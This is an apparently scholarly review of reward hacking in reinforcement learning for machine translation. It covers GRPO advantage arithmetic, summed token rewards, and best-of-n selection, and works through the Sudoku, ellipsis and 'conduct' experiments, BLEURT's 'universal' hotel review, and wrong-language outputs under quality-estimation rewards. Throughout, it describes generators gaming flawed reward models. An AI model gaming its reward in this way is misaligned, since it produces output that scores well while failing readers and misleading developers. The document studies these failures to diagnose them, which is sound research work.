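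Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor. *OR Else* (2026) explains that this prevents division by a standard deviation of zero or nearly zero. Li and colleagues add 0.0001. With this constant, a bonus of 0.001 still gives an advantage of about 2, so only much smaller bonuses lose most of their effect.

The result changes when the other translations are not tied. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the eight rewards before the bonus, and suppose that the translation with the phrase would otherwise score exactly the average. Its advantage is then

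$$A = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{s^2 + 7\delta^2/64}}$$

The advantage is about 0.09 if the bonus is a tenth of $s$, and about 0.83 if the bonus equals $s$. A small bonus now has a small effect, because differences in quality decide most of each translation's advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two samples per source, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The bonus then matters only when it exceeds the gap in quality and reverses the order, or when there is no gap.

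How often the samples nearly tie therefore matters. Near-ties seem most likely for short, easy sources, where all the samples are about equally good. Two analyses of GRPO describe the effect of near-ties in terms of random noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in the update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that the division magnifies tiny differences between responses, which is harmful when the rewards are noisy and close together, and reports better results in such cases when the division is removed. A lexical bonus is worse than random noise in one respect, because it always raises the scores of translations that contain the phrase, whereas much of the noise averages out over many sources.

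The size of the problem in practice is less certain. When Li and colleagues used the fractional reward with a 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps and training broke down. Training went well when they used a similar reward on another model and added a control on output length, and dividing by the group's spread even helped. They conclude that their result describes a worst case, not a typical one.

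Dividing the reward by the group's standard deviation $s$ also changes the effect of $\beta$. The algorithm does not divide the KL penalty, so the multiplier on the odds becomes roughly $e^{\delta/(\beta s)}$. This is an approximation because $s$ differs between sources and changes as the generator learns. For example, suppose the KL weight is 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues used, and the rewards for one source have a standard deviation of 2 points. A bonus of 0.1 points, on a reward with a range of 45, would then multiply the odds by $e^5$, or about 148.

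In the basic version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of an output the same advantage, so the update doesn't identify which words earned the reward. When a translation with "united nations" scores above its group's average, the update raises the probability of the phrase and of all the words around it. Over many sources, the surrounding words vary and appear in below-average translations about as often as in above-average ones, so the changes to their probabilities largely cancel. The phrase appears in above-average translations more often than expected by chance, so its probability keeps rising.

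### Rewards that add up over a sentence

Some reward models score each token instead of the whole translation. In one experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on MQM error annotations to predict whether each token was in an error-free span. The reward for a translation was the sum of its token scores, each between 0 and 1, with no discount for later tokens.

When the reward is the sum of positive token scores, any extra token raises it. A hypothetical translation of 20 tokens that each score 0.9 has a total reward of 18. Adding a harmless token that also scores 0.9 raises the total to 18.9, and even a doubtful token that scores 0.5 raises it to 18.5. If the reward were the average score, the harmless token would leave it at 0.9 and the doubtful one would lower it to about 0.88.

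This makes it hard to tell why a phrase has spread. Pang and colleagues found that an ellipsis ("...") earned a reward close to 1. Suppose that it scores 0.98 and an ordinary token scores 0.9. Replacing an ordinary token with the ellipsis adds 0.08 to the reward and, with their $\beta$ of 0.1, multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Inserting the ellipsis adds 0.98 and multiplies the odds by about 18,000. But inserting an ordinary token would multiply them by about 8,100, so most of the gain comes from adding a token, and only a factor of 2.2 is specific to the ellipsis.

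Both effects can work together, since an ellipsis fits into many sentences without making them ungrammatical. If a generator is rewarded for adding tokens, few others are less likely to do harm. To separate the effects, a researcher could train a second generator on the average token score and see whether the ellipsis still spread, or check whether other harmless tokens became more common at the same time.

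The same arithmetic affects where a sentence ends. Suppose the starting model has a 99.9% probability of stopping at some point, and one more token would score 0.9. At the optimum, the odds of continuing rise from 1 to 999 to about 8 to 1. If another token would always score well, the length limit is the only cap on the output. Pang and colleagues trained their translation systems for about a day and stopped before convergence, so their generators may not have come close to this optimum.

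Subtracting a fixed baseline from a sentence's total reward does not remove the incentive, because a longer sentence still scores above the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that also sums rewards, here for the steps of a mathematical argument, but first subtracts the group's average step reward from each one. Adding an average step then no longer raises the total. Adding an above-average step still does, so repeating a token with an undeservedly high score would still increase the reward.

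### Selection without training

Best-of-$n$ selection, or reranking, can also amplify a phrase, but unlike reinforcement learning, it leaves the generator unchanged. The system samples $n$ translations of a source and outputs the one with the highest reward.

If the phrase appears independently in 1% of samples, the chance that at least one of 64 contains it is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$$

If the samples are otherwise equally good, any bonus for the phrase means that selection will pick a translation that contains it, if there is one. A phrase in 1% of the samples would then appear in 47% of the final output, and a phrase in 0.1% would appear in about 6%. These are upper limits, since selection cannot pick a phrase that is in none of the samples.

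When the samples differ in quality, a translation with the phrase has to outscore the best of the others to be selected. If quality scores follow a normal distribution and the bonus equals one standard deviation, about 7% of the selected translations contain the phrase, as calculated by numerical integration. Selection makes the phrase about seven times as common, which is a much weaker effect than in the tied case.

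Selection alone can make a phrase only so much more frequent, because the model producing the samples doesn't change. Training the model on the selected translations removes this limit. For one comparison system, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the generator on these. In the tied case, with a phrase that appears in 1% of samples, about 28% of the selected translations would contain it. If the generator learned to reproduce that share, a second round of selection would put the phrase in practically every translation. Liu and colleagues describe a single round, and nothing in their results indicates that a phrase spread in this way.

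### Does the reward drive the change at all?

All of this assumes that the generator responds to its reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted that it responds much. They trained a German-to-English system with policy gradient and a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. The score rose almost as much, to 30.72, when they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output.

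"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" attributes much of the improvement from reinforcement learning to a "peakiness effect", in which the most probable tokens become more probable whatever the reward. With a positive constant reward and no baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever token the system wrote, and the system mostly writes tokens that were already likely. These updates cancel out on average, but in the paper's simulations a single step was far more likely to increase the combined probability of the ten most probable tokens than to decrease it.

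Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for each of the ten initially most probable tokens, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real system, when the correct token was not already first, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time. Minimum risk training gave similar results in the simulations.

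Two years later, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They suspected that the earlier system had little left to learn because its reinforcement learning used the same kind of text as its initial training. They compared two systems that both received BLEU rewards on German-to-English translations of talks. One had already trained on the talks, while the other had trained on a different collection and had to adapt to a new domain.

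| Training | Already trained on the talks | New to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| The same, with an average-reward baseline | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.7 | 27.1 |

*BLEU scores from Kiegeland and Kreutzer, with a beam size of 5 (the number of partial translations the system keeps while it searches).*

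The informative reward improved the first system only a little but the second a lot. The constant reward improved neither, although it increased the probability of the top token in the second system more than any of the BLEU rewards did. Peakiness alone therefore cannot explain the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked tokens could rise. Sampling at a higher temperature, which produces unlikely tokens more often, moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, and so did subtracting a baseline.

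If Choshen and colleagues are right that training can lift only tokens that were already near the top, a faulty reward would mainly cause overuse of words that the generator was already close to choosing. For other words, training would rarely approach the optimum that the exponential formula describes. Peakiness may also make a word more common during reinforcement learning, so before blaming the reward model, a researcher should train the same generator with a constant reward and check whether the word still becomes more common.

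Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply makes the problem more serious, because a reward that can add 6.7 BLEU points by moving a system toward the wording of a new domain can also move it toward a phrase that the reward model overrates. The update does not distinguish deserved reward from undeserved reward, so the measures that helped the system learn from a good reward, more exploration and a baseline, would also help it find and exploit a bad one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not test a learned reward model with a shortcut, since their rewards compared each translation with a reference.

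The reply is also the better guide to current practice. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a constant reward, which changed the 2019 system, now gives every output an advantage of exactly zero and causes no update apart from the KL penalty. Sampling is still a limit, because eight or even 64 samples will rarely include a phrase that has a very low probability under the starting model. Both sides agree that the starting probabilities matter a great deal, but they disagree about how far a reward can move a generator away from them. Kiegeland and Kreutzer have the stronger evidence on this, at least for systems that can still improve.

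## The experiments with Sudoku grids and Chinese to English translation

Pang and colleagues directly tested what happens when reinforcement learning uses a learned reward that overrates a pattern. They built reward models with known or suspected faults, used them to train generators, and examined the outputs, first on Sudoku puzzles and then on Chinese-to-English translation.

The models are small, with 43,000 parameters in the Sudoku generators and 82.6 million in the Chinese to English system. The experiments were meant to show that reward gaming can happen in text generation, and they do not establish how easily it happens in other settings.

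### Why Sudoku

A valid Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid of digits in which no row, column or 3 × 3 box contains the same digit twice. To make this a text generation task, Pang and colleagues wrote each grid row by row as a sequence of 81 digits. The generator receives the first $k$ digits, with $k$ chosen at random between 36 and 80, and writes the other $81-k$. Its success rate is the percentage of outputs that complete a valid grid.

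A few lines of code can check a Sudoku grid, so the experimenters knew the real quality of every output as well as its reward. To judge translations, they would have needed bilingual raters. They also made the rating data themselves, so they could plant a shortcut of any size. With real ratings, a researcher can only look for words that happen to appear alongside good labels. But Sudoku is less like language, because a grid is simply right or wrong and its digits have no meaning.

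Pang and colleagues generally chose the KL weight β that gave the highest reward on validation data. This suits a demonstration because it lets a faulty reward do more damage, and they acknowledge that a larger β might have produced lower rewards but better outputs. A developer who trusted the reward model would tune β the same way, but would probably choose a different value after reading a sample of the outputs.

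### Five hundred mislabelled grids

The first experiment imitates raters who keep making the same mistake. The rating data contain a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Pang and colleagues put 500 invalid grids ending in 7 (0.05% of the data) in the half labelled valid, and made sure no other grid ended in 7.

Most of the correctly labelled invalid grids were hard to recognise. The researchers made 300,000 by swapping two cells in a valid grid and 100,000 by removing cells. The remaining 100,000 were random. A small four-layer classifier learned to predict the probability that a grid was valid, and this probability became the reward.

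The classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the 50,000 grids in the test set. The researchers then gave it 1,000 random invalid grids that ended in 7, and it classified all of them as valid.

The test set could hardly have exposed this. As a random twentieth of the data, it would contain about 25 of the planted grids, and these were mislabeled too, so the classifier's answer of "valid" counted as correct. Correcting those labels would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

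In another check, the classifier rejected all 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 but had fewer than 81 digits. The collection included 100,000 grids with missing cells, all labelled invalid, and these examples apparently outweighed the final 7. The classifier had therefore learned something narrower than "a grid that ends in 7 is good". By analogy, a reward model for translation might stop rewarding "united nations" in the middle of gibberish if raters had judged enough gibberish.

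After maximum likelihood training, the generator completed 74.7% of the grids correctly, although its training data included the 500 bad ones. During reinforcement learning, the vast majority of its outputs soon ended in 7, and their share then oscillated around 80%. The average reward rose above 0.8, but valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout. This happened in two runs with different baselines.

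One in nine valid Sudoku grids ends in 7, because swapping two digits throughout a valid grid leaves it valid. But a final 7 is wrong for some inputs, just as "united nations" is wrong for a text about football. For example, if the input contains the top eight rows, the last column allows only one final digit. Only 0.1% of the reference completions here ended in 7, so that digit was hardly ever 7.

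Training seems to have increased the generator's reward only slightly. The starting generator's test outputs would have earned about 0.75 on average if the reward model had scored them correctly. Training raised the average to somewhat more than 0.8, while the success rate fell from 75% to under 15%. Randomly sampled outputs are often worse than test outputs, so the starting reward may have been lower and the gain larger. The shortcut was also much easier to learn than the task, because a correct completion can require 45 correct digits and the undeserved reward required only one.

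### A classifier that mostly checked the bottom row

All the labels in the second experiment were correct. The rating data consisted of 200,000 random valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last nine digits, which form the bottom row, included at least one repeat. This never happens in a valid grid, so a repeated digit in the bottom row predicted the label almost perfectly.

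The figure of 99.9% is what one would expect from grids filled at random. The probability that nine random digits are all different is

$$\frac{9!}{9^9} \approx 0.094\%$$

About 190 of the 200,000 invalid grids would therefore have a valid bottom row. A classifier that checked only that row would wrongly accept these 190, classify every other grid correctly and reach an accuracy of 99.95%. The classifier that Pang and colleagues trained reached 99.9%.

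They then counted the outputs that the generator produced during its first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Last nine digits | Valid outputs | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated digit | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |
| Repeated digit | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |

*Number of outputs, with the average reward in brackets.*

Of the outputs without a repeated digit, 92.8% were wrong, and the wrong ones received almost as much reward as the right ones. Only 6.6% of all outputs were valid.

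Unlike "united nations" or a final 7, this cue reflects a real requirement, because a valid grid must have nine different digits in its bottom row. A generator that repairs the row therefore removes a real fault, but the reward model checked too little else. This weakness resembles that of a translation metric that detects bad grammar but misses wrong meaning. It is serious, but it is not a lexical shortcut.

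The outputs with a repeated digit earned an average reward of 0.670, even though no valid grid has one. A likely reason is that each output completed a grid whose first 36 or more digits came from a valid Sudoku, whereas the invalid grids in the rating data were random throughout. The classifier had therefore been trained on almost no grids that were nearly right. If so, covariate shift produced much of the undeserved reward, and the non-repetition cue accounts for only about 0.31 of it, the difference between 0.983 and 0.670.

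The counts show that the reward model was badly fooled, but not how much reinforcement learning increased the pattern, because the paper does not report how often the starting generator wrote a bottom row without repeats. The first experiment is better evidence of the increase because its starting point is known.

### A reward for every token of a translation

In the translation experiment, Pang and colleagues had to find out which shortcuts the ratings contained, because they had not planted any themselves. The reward was the sum of token scores from the scorer they had trained on MQM error annotations.

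This scorer began as a trained translation system. Its encoder processes the Chinese source and its decoder processes the English translation. A decoder normally processes each token without access to later ones, but the researchers removed this restriction so that the whole sentence could affect every score. The scorer therefore had the information needed to determine whether a word belonged in a translation.

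One sentence in the paper defines the reward as the probability that a token is erroneous. This must be a slip, because that reward would have trained the generator to make errors. Tokens that annotators nearly always accepted would have scored close to 0, but the plots show such a token scoring close to 1. The slides for the conference talk by Pang and colleagues also label correct words 1 and wrong words 0.

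The token in those plots is the ellipsis ("..."). Annotators had left 98.3% of its occurrences unmarked. During reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, the ellipsis kept a reward close to 1, and the share of sampled translations that contained it rose to more than three quarters. The total reward per translation also rose, but BLEU never passed 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

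When Pang and colleagues trained other scorers and generators, the generators overused other words. One overused "conduct", producing a translation in which dozens of countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". The slides also list "in accordance with" as an exploited expression. In one place they report no improvement in BLEU from the "conduct" training, and in another they report a marginal improvement.

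The lower BLEU score in the ellipsis run is only moderate evidence of worse translations. BLEU compares wording, so an ellipsis lowers the score wherever the reference has none, even if a reader would barely notice it. The sentence about the virus is stronger evidence, because it is nonsense regardless of the Chinese source. In all three faulty outputs from "conduct" runs that the paper and slides reproduce, the verb follows "been able to". The generator may therefore have learned to overuse a longer pattern, and a count of single words would reveal only part of it.

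### Is 98.3% unusually high?

Annotators left the ellipsis unmarked 98.3% of the time, but the paper does not give the base rate for all tokens, so it is unclear whether this is unusually high. If 98% of all tokens were error-free, the ellipsis would be about average.

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned translation systems on MQM annotations from WMT 2020 and 2021, including about 31,000 Chinese to English translations. On average, 13.6% of the tokens in a Chinese to English translation were part of an error, so about 86.4% were error-free.

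The ellipsis does stand out against this base rate. Annotators included it in an error 1.7% of the time, one eighth of the average rate. Its odds of being error-free were about 58 to 1, compared with 6.4 to 1 for the average token. An error-free rate of 95% would stand out less, since its odds of 19 to 1 are about three times the average.

The two figures aren't perfectly comparable. The 13.6% is an average that gives short and long translations equal weight, and the percentage varied widely between translations (the standard deviation was 19 points). Pang and colleagues' data also included some human references, which presumably had fewer errors. Neither difference seems likely to account for a gap of 12 percentage points.

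The number of ellipses in the data is unknown too. If there were only 58 and annotators left 57 of them unmarked, the rate would round to 98.3%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 99.7%, which is above the base rate. But such an interval is valid only if the researcher chose the token in advance. A researcher who searches thousands of tokens for suspicious ones will find some with high rates by luck.

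The choice of comparison group may matter more than any of this. An annotator who marks a mistranslated noun has no reason to include the full stop, so commas and full stops may well have rates near 98% too. If they do, the scorer has learned that punctuation is seldom wrong, which is true of the rated translations. We would then need another explanation for why the ellipsis spread and the comma apparently did not.

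The five-error limit may also make punctuation look better than it is. A minor punctuation error carries a penalty of only 0.1 points, so a needless ellipsis would be among the first errors left unmarked.

Labelling whole spans causes another distortion. Zhang and colleagues discuss a translation in which the annotator marked "a story about" because the source meant "an example of". The words "a" and "about" then count as errors along with "story", although they may be reasonable. A token's error-free rate therefore depends partly on its neighbours. Tokens that often appear next to difficult nouns will look worse than tokens that usually appear between clauses, such as an ellipsis.

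Even a complete set of base rates would cover only the ellipses that other translation systems had produced. Many of these probably matched an ellipsis in the Chinese text, so annotators had no reason to object. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how good a translation is when a generator has inserted an ellipsis that the source lacks.

### What else could explain the spread

The ellipsis may also have spread as filler, since each extra token adds to a summed reward. As a rough estimate, replacing an average token, which scores 0.864, with an ellipsis, which scores 0.983, adds 0.119 to the reward. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds by 3.3 at the optimum, so the ellipsis would have had to start in nearly half of all translations to reach three quarters of them. Inserting an ellipsis instead adds the full 0.983, so a starting share of about 0.02% would be enough.

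This estimate treats the annotators' rates as the scorer's scores and considers only one ellipsis per translation. It also assumes that training reached the optimum, although the researchers stopped it after 24 hours. The scorer may have rated the generator's ordinary words far below 0.864, which would make replacement more profitable. Still, the two starting shares are so far apart that the summing probably accounts for much of the effect.

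"Conduct" is harder to explain as filler because it needs an object and has to replace another verb. But "has been able to conduct" is a longer way to write "conducted", and it adds the scores of four more words. Both effects could have contributed here, and we can't separate them using the published outputs.

Pang and colleagues could have tested whether the association caused the ellipsis to spread. They could have removed it from the rating data, for example by adding translations with misplaced ellipses and labelling those ellipses as errors, and then retrained the scorer and the generator. If the ellipsis had stopped spreading, the association would have been the cause. They could also have given every token the same reward, which would still favour longer translations but not any particular word. The paper reports neither test for the translation system. In the first Sudoku experiment,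 however, the researchers had planted the association themselves and could check how the classifier treated it.

The slides include the question of whether one can simply remove the spurious feature. It appears with "conduct", the ellipsis and "in accordance with" beside a picture of a whack-a-mole game, which suggests that if a developer removed one expression, another would take its place. Different runs favoured different words, which fits this view and also means that the annotations alone did not determine which word would spread. If repeated training on the same annotations gives "conduct" a high score in one scorer but not in another, chance must play a part in training, and the error-free rate of "conduct" can't be the whole explanation.

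The paper gives no accuracy for the translation scorer either. The Sudoku experiments show that a reward model can score almost perfectly on its test and still ruin a generator, but the translation experiment can't show this without a test result for its scorer. Even a high accuracy could overstate how well the scorer detects errors, since labeling every token error-free would be right about 86% of the time.

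Later results suggest that marking errors is very difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro some annotated translations as examples and asked it to mark errors in their own system's output. Human annotators had marked only 14% of the characters that Gemini marked as errors, and Gemini found 29% of the characters that the annotators had marked. A model that the team had fine-tuned on MQM annotations did worse than Gemini in an earlier comparison. These figures come from other models and other texts, so they don't measure how good the 2022 scorer was. But they make it plausible that the scorer was unreliable in many ways, and that some of its undeserved rewards had nothing to do with particular words.

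The translation experiment therefore establishes that overuse occurred more firmly than it establishes why. A generator trained on human error annotations came to overuse a few expressions, at least one of which made its sentences absurd. The ellipsis was associated with error-free labels, a plausible cause of its high score. It is unknown how much of the overuse came from this association, from adding up token scores, and from a generally weak scorer.

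### Outputs of a kind that nobody had rated

Pang and colleagues treat covariate shift as a separate problem, and their third Sudoku experiment isolates it. The rating data contained 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all ending in 1. The classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on its test set. It mistook only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1 for valid, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

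In the first experiment, false labels had taught the classifier to accept invalid grids ending in 7, and it accepted all of them. In this experiment, no labels covered grids ending in digits from 2 to 9, and the classifier's guesses were wrong about two thirds of the time. The result was equally bad for the generator, because the reward model only had to be wrong often enough for the generator to find its mistakes during training.

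The paper also has two cases with real text, one of which is the faithfulness classifier that led to nearly empty summaries. In the task, AgreeSum, a system must summarise a group of articles while staying faithful to each one. The classifier was 79% accurate. The researchers concede that a nearly empty summary may technically be faithful, since it claims almost nothing. Better coverage in the rating data would not necessarily solve this problem. The reward left out usefulness, which is a separate requirement, so even a perfect faithfulness classifier could accept such a summary.

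In the other case, they trained a German to English system with BLEURT as the reward. The BLEURT test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens became more repetitive as training went on. One output about foster children in fiction ends by repeating "and then, you know".

In reference translations of these long sentences, 12% of three-token sequences were repeated. During the first 45,000 training steps, outputs with a share above 40% averaged a BLEURT score of 42.7, and those with a share below 20% averaged 42.3. The two groups translated different sentences, so these averages don't isolate the effect of repetition, but they show no sign of the heavy penalty that a human rater would presumably have given. Repetition remained a problem even with a large β. The analysis covers only very long sentences, so it doesn't show that shorter translations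 had the same problem.

A program can produce repetitive translations and label them as bad, so developers can fill this gap without more work from raters. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) did this in *xCOMET*, where they trained a metric that scores translations and marks their errors. They considered MQM collections extremely unbalanced, with too few critical errors, so they added artificial examples that repeat a sequence of two to four words from the translation up to ten times.

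## Translation systems trained on published metrics

Pang and colleagues built the scorer in the ellipsis experiment themselves, and their generator was small. Published metrics were trained on much larger collections of ratings, and developers now use them to train models with billions of parameters. Training on these metrics has also failed badly, though the documented failures mostly involve whole sentences, the wrong language or invented content. It is harder to tell from the published results whether these systems also overuse particular words.

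### A hotel review for every source text

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues used minimum risk training to compare six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. For each metric, they trained existing translation systems in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, using 12 candidate translations of each source sentence. They kept the version of each system that scored highest on the training metric and checked how its scores on the other metrics had changed.

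Training the English to German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU score to zero. The system translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same hotel review, and another 386 as a copy of that review with one extra capital letter. Together, the two versions account for 36% of the outputs.

The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff twice. It also contains "hilfehilfsbereit", a made-up German word that would mean something like "help-helpful".

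BLEURT compares a translation with a reference translation, not with the source text. Yan and colleagues scored the review against unrelated references, and it got 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." They call a sentence that scores highly against unrelated references a universal translation. If the collapsed system's outputs averaged about 0.85, a 15% rise means that the original translations averaged about 0.74, so the review would have outscored a typical real translation.

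| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | 250 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | 100 |

*Relative change in each metric after training on BLEURT. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.*

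The damage was severe only in translation out of English. BLEURT may be less reliable for German, Chinese and Finnish than for English, but the experiment did not test this. The number of steps also differed. BLEURT peaked within 550 steps in translation into English, whereas the English to German system was still reaching higher scores after thousands. Early in the German run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT and only BLEU and BERTScore fell, so a developer who stopped there might have considered the training a success.

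BARTScore did even more harm, lowering BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six directions. From German to English, the system's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times, which it produced for 141 test sentences. BARTScore measures how probable one text is under a language model, given another text. Yan and colleagues suggest that such a metric favours text that is easy to generate, like a repeated word. BARTScore is not fitted to human ratings, so bad ratings can't be the cause here, and metrics that aren't learned from ratings can also reward nonsense.

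Another system was trained on a version of BARTScore that measures recall, meaning the probability of the reference given the translation. It learned suffixes that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score. The score doesn't fall because the correct translation still makes the reference probable. This doesn't fully explain why the suffixes spread, since training doesn't favor a suffix that leaves the score unchanged. The suffixes may have raised the score slightly, or they may have spread by chance because the score didn't penalize them.

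### Where the hotel review came from

Yan and colleagues searched the English to German system's training corpus for similar sentences and found many hotel reviews. The examples they print praise the location, the clean rooms and the friendly staff. A system trained on many such sentences can easily produce them, even for an unrelated source, so they can appear among the candidates that minimum risk training reinforces.

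The researchers found the reviews in the corpus, and it is reasonable to infer that the reviews affected the generator. However, the researchers do not report testing this by removing the reviews and repeating both stages of training.

It is much less clear why BLEURT gives the review a high score. BLEURT's training data include human ratings of translations and a large amount of synthetic data. Yan and colleagues point out that this material comes from translation corpora too, and suggest that the same imbalance made BLEURT lenient toward hotel reviews. This is a conjecture, since they did not retrain BLEURT on other data.

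Covariate shift could explain the score equally well. Raters judge attempts to translate a given source, so their ratings are unlikely to include a hotel review as a translation of "123". BLEURT then has to extrapolate, and may do so badly whatever its training data contain about hotels. The review's odd wording fits this explanation. Besides the invented word, it has the abbreviation "ggf." in one sentence and the full word, "gegebenenfalls", in the next, while the corpus reviews printed in the paper are more ordinary. Training seems to have started from a familiar kind of sentence and altered it until BLEURT scored it even higher.

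### A favoured phrase and a favoured sentence

A generator that exploits a favoured phrase such as "united nations" can still translate the rest of the source, and the phrase then adds a bonus to the translation's score. The hotel review is a universal translation, which scores well whatever the reference is, so the generator can earn a high reward without using the source at all.

The two faults therefore need different tests. Yan and colleagues measured repetition by the entropy of the system's outputs:

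$$H = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of outputs that are identical to sentence $i$. If all 3,003 outputs are different, $H = \log_2 3003 = 11.55$, which is also the entropy of the human references. The system trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58, the same as that of a system that used 96 sentences equally often. But if a system put "united nations" into every translation and the translations still differed from one another, the entropy would still be 11.55.

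The hotel review shares almost no word sequences with the references, so BLEU falls to zero. One unnecessary phrase in an otherwise sound translation lowers BLEU much less. In the ellipsis run of Pang and colleagues, BLEU was at least 9% below its starting value.

Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 3% to 15%, depending on the translation direction, and training on UniTE lowered it by 6% to 39%. Scores on COMET and UniTE mostly rose. Yan and colleagues think the systems may have chosen synonyms for words in the reference translations, and that COMET and UniTE may be more robust than BLEURT.

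A lexical shortcut could produce the same pattern of scores. If COMET and UniTE both overrated a word, a generator trained on either metric would use the word more, and both scores would rise while BLEU fell. The two metrics are based on the same pretrained language model, and their scores were strongly correlated. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a defect that all the metrics share. They report counts of whole sentences but not of words, so either explanation remains possible.

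Some phrases in the hotel review could raise BLEURT scores by themselves. The published scores are for the complete review, so they don't show whether a few words account for most of the reward. One could test this by inserting "Lage vom Hotel" ("location of the hotel") into ordinary translations and checking whether their scores go up.

### Rewards that compare a translation only with its source

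In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three quality estimation models as rewards. These models score a translation using only the source text, whereas BLEURT compares it with a correct translation. The team tested the rewards on two groups of languages with two generators, the language model Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the translation model NLLB (1.3 billion).

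The method repeats best-of-$n$ selection and fine-tunes the generator on the winners after each round. Each round uses 1,024 source sentences and eight sampled translations of each. Training ran for 10 rounds with Llama 2 and 20 with NLLB.

When COMET-QE-DA was the reward model, the reward rose while BLEURT scores fell in three of the four settings. He et al. call this over-optimisation. BLEURT could serve as a check here, despite the hotel review, because training did not use it and so did not push the generator toward its weaknesses.

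One example is a Chinese line that introduces the rules for drinking Red Label whisky. The reward model ranked two wrong outputs above the correct English translation, which scored 2.84. A version that went on to invent five rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58.

Such errors were rare in early and middle training but could surge later. Repeated selection can produce this pattern even if the reward model's preference never changes. Suppose 1% of samples contain a fault that the reward model favours, and the samples are otherwise equally good. The reward model selects one of eight samples for each source text, and the generator then produces the fault as often as it appeared in the selected samples. The fault would appear in about 8% of outputs after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Real fine-tuning changes the generator less per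 round, so the rise would take longer.

The worst case with COMET-QE-DA was NLLB on the languages with little training data.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
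| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

*Test scores before and after training.*

He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found many in the wrong language. The average COMET score still rose by 2.4 points, even though this version of COMET compares each translation with a reference. Most of the rise came from Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET went up by 16.5 points while BLEURT and chrF both dropped sharply. In this case, chrF, which simply matches characters, reflected translation quality better than COMET.

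The same reward worked well with the other generator, Llama 2, whose average BLEURT score on these four directions rose from 58.6 to 69.6. A flawed reward model can greatly improve one system and severely degrade another. He and colleagues suspect that the languages, the reward model and the starting system all affect the result. A system that already occasionally translates into the wrong language would give the reward model more such outputs to select.

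They also warn that most published quality estimation models and evaluation metrics learn from the human ratings collected at WMT. If a word correlates with high ratings in that data, the reward model and the metric used to check the result may both overrate it, in which case the check would confirm an improvement that did not happen.

### Korean for Chinese, and other holes

Newer metrics have similar weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards.

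They print examples of faulty outputs with their MetricX scores, which run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

| Intended direction | Output | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| English to Chinese | Chinese with an invented clause about athletes' worries | −2.05 |
| English to Chinese | paraphrase in English | −3.08 |
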